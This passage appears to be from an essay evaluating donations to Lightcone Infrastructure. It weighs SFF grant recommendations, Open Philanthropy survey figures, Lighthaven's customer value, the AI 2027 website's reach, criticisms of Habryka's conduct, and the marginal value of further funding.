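Zvi Mowshowitz was a recommender in the second half of 2021, when SFF recommended $880,000 for Lightcone out of about $9.6 million. He later explained that he was wary of community infrastructure in general. He thought donors should be very sceptical of plans to do good by giving people like themselves more money or influence, and only somewhat less sceptical of plans to build a community of such people. He also thought SFF had been much too eager to fund the EA Infrastructure Fund.

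He made an exception for Lightcone, which was then offering people who worked on AI safety an office in Berkeley, free meals and help with practical chores. In his experience, small inconveniences took up a surprising amount of their time, so removing them was a cheap way to get more done. He could not fund Lightcone himself because of a conflict of interest, but wrote that he would happily have done so. He was less sure about LessWrong. He thought it probably deserved more investment, but that the grant would not go towards it. He also thought that money could not improve the site without the right people.

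The 2021 recommendation is weak evidence of how Lightcone compared with other applicants. According to Mowshowitz, the round had more money than good uses for it, and any recommender given the whole budget would have returned a substantial part. An applicant mostly had to be better than nothing. Habryka was also a recommender in that round, though the usual recusal rules applied.

The 2025 results are more detailed. The Survival and Flourishing Fund published how much each track recommended for every applicant.

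| Source of recommendation | For Lightcone | For all applicants | Lightcone's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | $1,245,000 | $14.97 million | 8.3% |
| Freedom Track | $26,000 | $13.99 million | 0.2% |
| Fairness Track | $0 | $1.80 million | 0% |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | $40,000 | $3.58 million | 1.1% |

Only the AI Futures Project and SecureDNA, which screens orders for dangerous DNA, got more from the Main Track than Lightcone did, so at least one of the track's six recommenders must have rated Lightcone very highly. The others' opinions are harder to tell. The Freedom Track's $26,000 doesn't necessarily reflect a low opinion of Lightcone, since the Main Track was giving so much, and unpublished recusals may have kept some recommenders from giving anything. Lightcone's low matching rate also raised its score.

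Nate Soares of MIRI, one of the Main Track's recommenders, had clear ties to Lightcone. He co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book whose website and marketing materials Lightcone worked on, and Habryka lists him among people who have donated to Lightcone or strongly recommended it. If SFF recused Soares, the $1.2 million reflects the views of recommenders with fewer known ties to Lightcone; otherwise, some of it may reflect a collaborator's opinion.

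Mowshowitz had become more enthusiastic about Lightcone by 2025. In a guide for donors, he made it his first choice in any category and thought it could make excellent use of more than ten times its roughly $3 million annual cost. Besides his seat on CFAR's board, he disclosed that he has long been friends with the staff and that his writing appears on LessWrong. Although he knows Lightcone better than most evaluators do, these ties also give him more reason to favor it.

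### Open Philanthropy's surveys

Open Philanthropy surveyed about 200 people in 2020 and about 350 in 2023. It invited people it thought were doing especially promising work on threats such as advanced AI, and asked what had drawn them into the work or made them better at it. For the first survey, it gave more weight to people whose work it expected to matter more, then compared each organisation's influence with its cost. Lightcone Infrastructure's 2024 appeal includes the results.

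| Organisation | Cost per impact point, 2020 |
|---|---|
| SPARC | $9 |
| LessWrong | $46 |
| 80,000 Hours | $88 |
| Centre for Effective Altruism and its forum | $223 |
| CFAR | $273 |

On this measure, LessWrong achieved almost twice as much per dollar as 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice. SPARC, a summer programme for school students, did even better, but volunteers do most of its work and the estimate leaves out the value of their time. The comparison is also incomplete, because Open Philanthropy chose which organisations to compare partly by how easily it could find their budgets.

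For the 2023 survey, Open Philanthropy shared only the number of people who put each item among their top four influences. LessWrong had about 40 mentions, not counting Yudkowsky's writing, and Lightcone's other work had about 15. Habryka divided the total by Lightcone's spending from 2020 to early 2023 and got 6.8 mentions per million dollars, compared with 6.4 for 80,000 Hours.

His own inputs give Lightcone a slightly larger lead. His results for 80,000 Hours and the effective altruism conferences both imply that he counted about three and a quarter years of spending. The last column applies that period to everyone.

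| Organisation or programme | Mentions | Spending per year | Habryka's result | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightcone, with LessWrong | 55 | $2.3 million | 6.8 | 7.4 |
| 80,000 Hours | 125 | $6 million | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| University groups | 90 | $5 million | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| Effective altruism conferences | 70 | $6 million | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Neither version supports a precise ranking. Some of the budgets are guesses, and somebody who named both LessWrong and Lightcone would count twice. A mention could mean anything from a useful article to a change of career. Leaving out Yudkowsky's writing, which had another 45 mentions, may understate LessWrong's influence, though he wrote much of it before Lightcone existed. Habryka called the division an abuse of numbers and concluded only that Lightcone was competitive with the best alternatives.

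Eli Rose, the Open Philanthropy grantmaker, broadly accepted the method but warned that it could not measure harm well. People who had benefited from LessWrong were more likely to be in the survey, and anyone the site had put off working on AI risk would probably never have been invited. The survey also could not show whether the same conversations would have happened elsewhere, or gone better there.

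Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, described how LessWrong's users could have done harm by making the dangers of AI seem like an eccentric concern. Governments' response to AI might depend on who first comes to mind when they hear about those dangers, so the harm could outweigh the good done by all the users' research. Kokotajlo thought it at least as easy to imagine the site preventing a catastrophe, and he and his wife gave Lightcone $10,000. Lightcone was already working with his organisation at the time.

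Rose still thought LessWrong had been strongly positive and that Lightcone could reasonably be among the best options for donors who share its goals. His opinion is useful partly because he had few personal reasons to hold it. He said he felt no debt to LessWrong and had never much liked its atmosphere.

His main doubt was about the value of additional funding. Users write most of what appears on LessWrong, so LessWrong might keep much of its value on a smaller budget. He guessed that Lightcone's returns diminish three to ten times more steeply than those of many other grantees, though he called the number "very made-up". If he is even roughly right, the next dollar could do more good at 80,000 Hours even if LessWrong has been twice as cost-effective on average.

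### What Lighthaven is worth to its customers

The surveys provide almost no information about Lighthaven because they cover a period before it was in regular use. Habryka estimated its value from what customers were willing to pay. In 2024 Lightcone asked organisations it already knew for the highest price at which they would still choose Lighthaven over their next-best option. It then set the price halfway between that figure and the extra cost of hosting them.

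Lightcone Infrastructure's customers on average valued events at Lighthaven at about twice the extra cost of hosting them. To take an invented example with the same proportions, suppose a workshop would cost Lighthaven $20,000 to host and its organisers would pay up to $40,000. They would pay $30,000, leaving each side $10,000 better off, and the event would be worth a third more to the organisers than they paid.

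If the same proportion holds for Lighthaven's 2025 revenue, the venue was worth about $4.3 million to its customers, about $1.1 million more than they paid. It cost donors $400,000 that year.

The true value could be higher, because customers had a reason to understate their maximum (a higher answer meant a higher price) and many raised their estimates after the event. But Lightcone used this method with only some customers and has since moved towards ordinary bargaining, so the proportion may not have held in 2025.

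The estimate also assumes that the customers' work is worth paying for. A donor who would gladly fund a safety conference should count the money it saves at Lighthaven as a benefit, but should count the savings against Lighthaven if they think an event is harmful. Doubling the donations would not double the benefit, because the venue was already running short of free dates in 2024.

### AI 2027

Habryka's case for Lightcone in 2025 relied heavily on its work on the *AI 2027* website. He compared the site with 80,000 Hours, which measures its reach in hours of attention. Readers had spent about 745,000 hours on *AI 2027* by December, more than the 579,000 hours that 80,000 Hours reported in total in its latest annual report. Because 80,000 Hours spends about $15 million a year, he reasoned that *AI 2027* was worth at least that much. He gave Lightcone 30% of the credit, or $4.5 million, which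 was more than twice what it needed from donors in a normal year.

The AI Futures Project's estimates gave Lightcone closer to 15%. That would halve the figure to about $2.25 million, still slightly more than a normal year's donations. A bigger problem is that an hour spent reading a scenario may not be worth as much as an hour spent choosing a career. Habryka acknowledged that attention is easier to measure than whether the ideas improved anything, and he thought the scenario's timelines were too short. The calculation supports little beyond his claim that Lightcone can reach a very large audience.

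### Objections to Lightcone's conduct

In *Reasons against donating to Lightcone Infrastructure*, Mikhail Samin (2025) argues that Habryka is a poor partner for other groups. Samin had told Habryka about a third party's plans, hoping that Habryka and the third party would cooperate, and immediately afterwards asked him to use the information only for that. A week later, Habryka replied that he would not agree to this and had already told some people. In Samin's account, Habryka defended himself by saying he had not accepted any conditions before hearing the information, though he said he would not make it public.

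Habryka's position is common, since people normally agree to keep a secret before they hear it. But he would have lost little by keeping this one, and groups that want Lightcone's help now have a reason to agree on confidentiality first. Samin does not identify the third party or its plans, so outsiders cannot judge how much harm Habryka did. One reader who also would not donate to Lightcone found the story too vague to follow. LessWrong's users voted Samin's post down to a score of −60, but they are hardly neutral on whether to fund LessWrong.

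Kokotajlo, by contrast, wrote that Lightcone's standards of honesty and integrity were perhaps the highest of any group in the field. He and Samin were judging different things. Lightcone is unusually open about its finances and mistakes, and the dislike of secrecy behind that openness could also make it a bad place to take a confidential plan.

The second complaint is about Lighthaven's customers. The venue hosted an event where OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman spoke. According to a later version of the post, *Sharing information about Lightcone Infrastructure*, Habryka said he would also be willing to let AI companies recruit there for work on making AI more powerful, perhaps at a higher price. Some of Samin's friends regretted their donations when they heard this.

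A surcharge would bring in money for LessWrong, but it would not address the concern of donors who think such recruitment makes a catastrophe more likely. They gave to a venue advertised as a place for improving humanity's long-term future. Hosting a talk by Altman is easier to defend, since people who worry about AI have good reason to question those who build it. Samin does not report that any company has held a recruiting event there.

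### What more money would buy

Samin also thinks LessWrong should cost much less. He doubts that it should take many hundreds of thousands of dollars a year to run and moderate a website and add some features with volunteers' help. In the comments on Lightcone Infrastructure's 2024 appeal, Habryka put server costs at about $120,000 and labour at about $800,000 for the equivalent of four people. They therefore disagree mostly about how many staff LessWrong needs.

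Habryka predicted that LessWrong would slowly die within three or four years if development slowed a lot. He pointed to the old site, which kept its moderators and servers but declined without new development, partly because it adapted badly to mobile phones. He expected AI chatbots to require a similar adaptation, and guessed that they already sent LessWrong 15% to 20% of its new users. The old site is only one example, and it may have declined for other reasons too. But moderation has become harder. New submissions to LessWrong more than tripled in 2025, and many of them broke the site's rules on AI-generated writing.

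Some of the spending is harder to defend. Lightcone spent about eight months of staff time rebuilding LessWrong's code in 2025, which made the site faster and its code easier for AI coding tools to work on. Habryka admitted that his staff disagreed about whether it was worth it.

One commenter in 2024 thought LessWrong was a clear success but doubted that new features improved it, and worried that its pages were becoming cluttered. Habryka posted pictures of the same page taken a year apart to show that it had become simpler. The commenter became more optimistic about paying for development but was still unimpressed by Lightcone's existing plans for AI features.

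Another asked why Lightcone did not halve its salaries, since it had budgeted $1.4 million for six people, or about $230,000 each. In *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us*, Pollock makes a similar calculation with seven staff and gets $200,000. Habryka replied that these figures include office space, food, insurance and payroll taxes, and that average salaries were about 20% lower. Lightcone had already halved salaries for the previous six to eight months. Habryka had given up his own salary and donated about $300,000.

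Lightcone usually pays its staff about 70% of what they could earn in industry, so halving their pay leaves them with roughly a third of industry pay. Habryka did not think he could keep people at that level. The low pay is good evidence against the charge of extravagance, but the cut also means that some new donations would restore salaries rather than fund extra work. That could still be worthwhile if it kept experienced staff from leaving.

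Several donors wanted to fund LessWrong and Lighthaven separately. One had given $500 but no more because he thought most of it would go to the venue. Habryka explained that LessWrong needed most of the money, and the donor doubled his gift. Another commenter would have recommended Lighthaven to anyone, but thought LessWrong encouraged groupthink and drew discussion away from independent blogs.

A third commenter tested the last claim by counting comments on Mowshowitz's blog. The blog had 284 comments in three months of 2017, before the new LessWrong opened, and 259 on a series he published over two months in 2020. Readers left even more comments on LessWrong's copies of the 2020 posts. This suggests that LessWrong added to the discussion of Mowshowitz's work, but he is only one writer, and the count doesn't measure the quality of the comments. The critic said he still preferred the smaller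 number of comments on the blogs.

Habryka does not let donors choose between LessWrong and Lighthaven, because the same staff work on both. He expected about 65% of their time to go to LessWrong in 2025. The arrangement makes it easy to move people to whatever seems most useful, but it also exposes each project to the other's problems, so a donor who cares only about LessWrong still has to consider Lighthaven's mortgage.

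The Survival and Flourishing Fund's simulation of a larger 2025 budget gives the most direct evidence about extra money. Two entries list Lightcone as the receiving charity. Neither would get anything from another $5 million, but they would get $180,000 and $40,000 from another $15 million. Their places in the alphabetical list suggest these entries are for two sponsored projects, AI Lab Watch and John Wentworth's research.

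SFF left out any addition that was both under $100,000 and less than a tenth of what the applicant requested. If neither entry is for Lightcone itself, the recommenders would have given it less than $100,000 of the extra $15 million. METR, which tests what AI systems can do, would have received $1.21 million. Recusals may have lowered Lightcone's figure, but the recommenders who were willing to give it $1.3 million apparently saw better uses for additional money.

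Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who was not involved in the process, reached a similar conclusion. He gave Lightcone $3,000 in 2024, mainly because he had benefited from LessWrong and thought its users should share the cost. But he thought money beyond the roughly $3 million Lightcone needed to avoid serious cuts would probably do more good elsewhere.

Another donor used invented numbers to explain why other work might be a better use of money even if Lightcone is very good. Suppose there are ten kinds of AI safety work, each worth one point, and Lightcone makes all of them 20% better. Lightcone is then worth two points, twice as much as the average organisation. But if the best policy work is worth five, a donor who can identify it should fund that instead. Lightcone suits donors who are unsure which work matters most, because it helps a little with many kinds.

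Habryka disagrees that Lightcone is close to its limit. In December 2025 he wanted to build AI tools for LessWrong's writers, help new donors find projects and produce more material for the public, possibly including videos. Rose had been sceptical of some items on Lightcone's 2024 list, which already included the AI tools and the work for donors. Few of these plans have a track record that an evaluator could check, although *AI 2027* supports the case for the public work.

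Without the deferred interest payment, Greenblatt's threshold would be nearer $2 million for 2026, well below SFF's latest recommendation. If Lightcone spreads the money over two years, most of it will fund LessWrong and the existing team, and LessWrong's record is a reasonable guide to the value of that spending. If Lightcone spends it faster, donors will rely much more on Habryka's judgment about what to build next.
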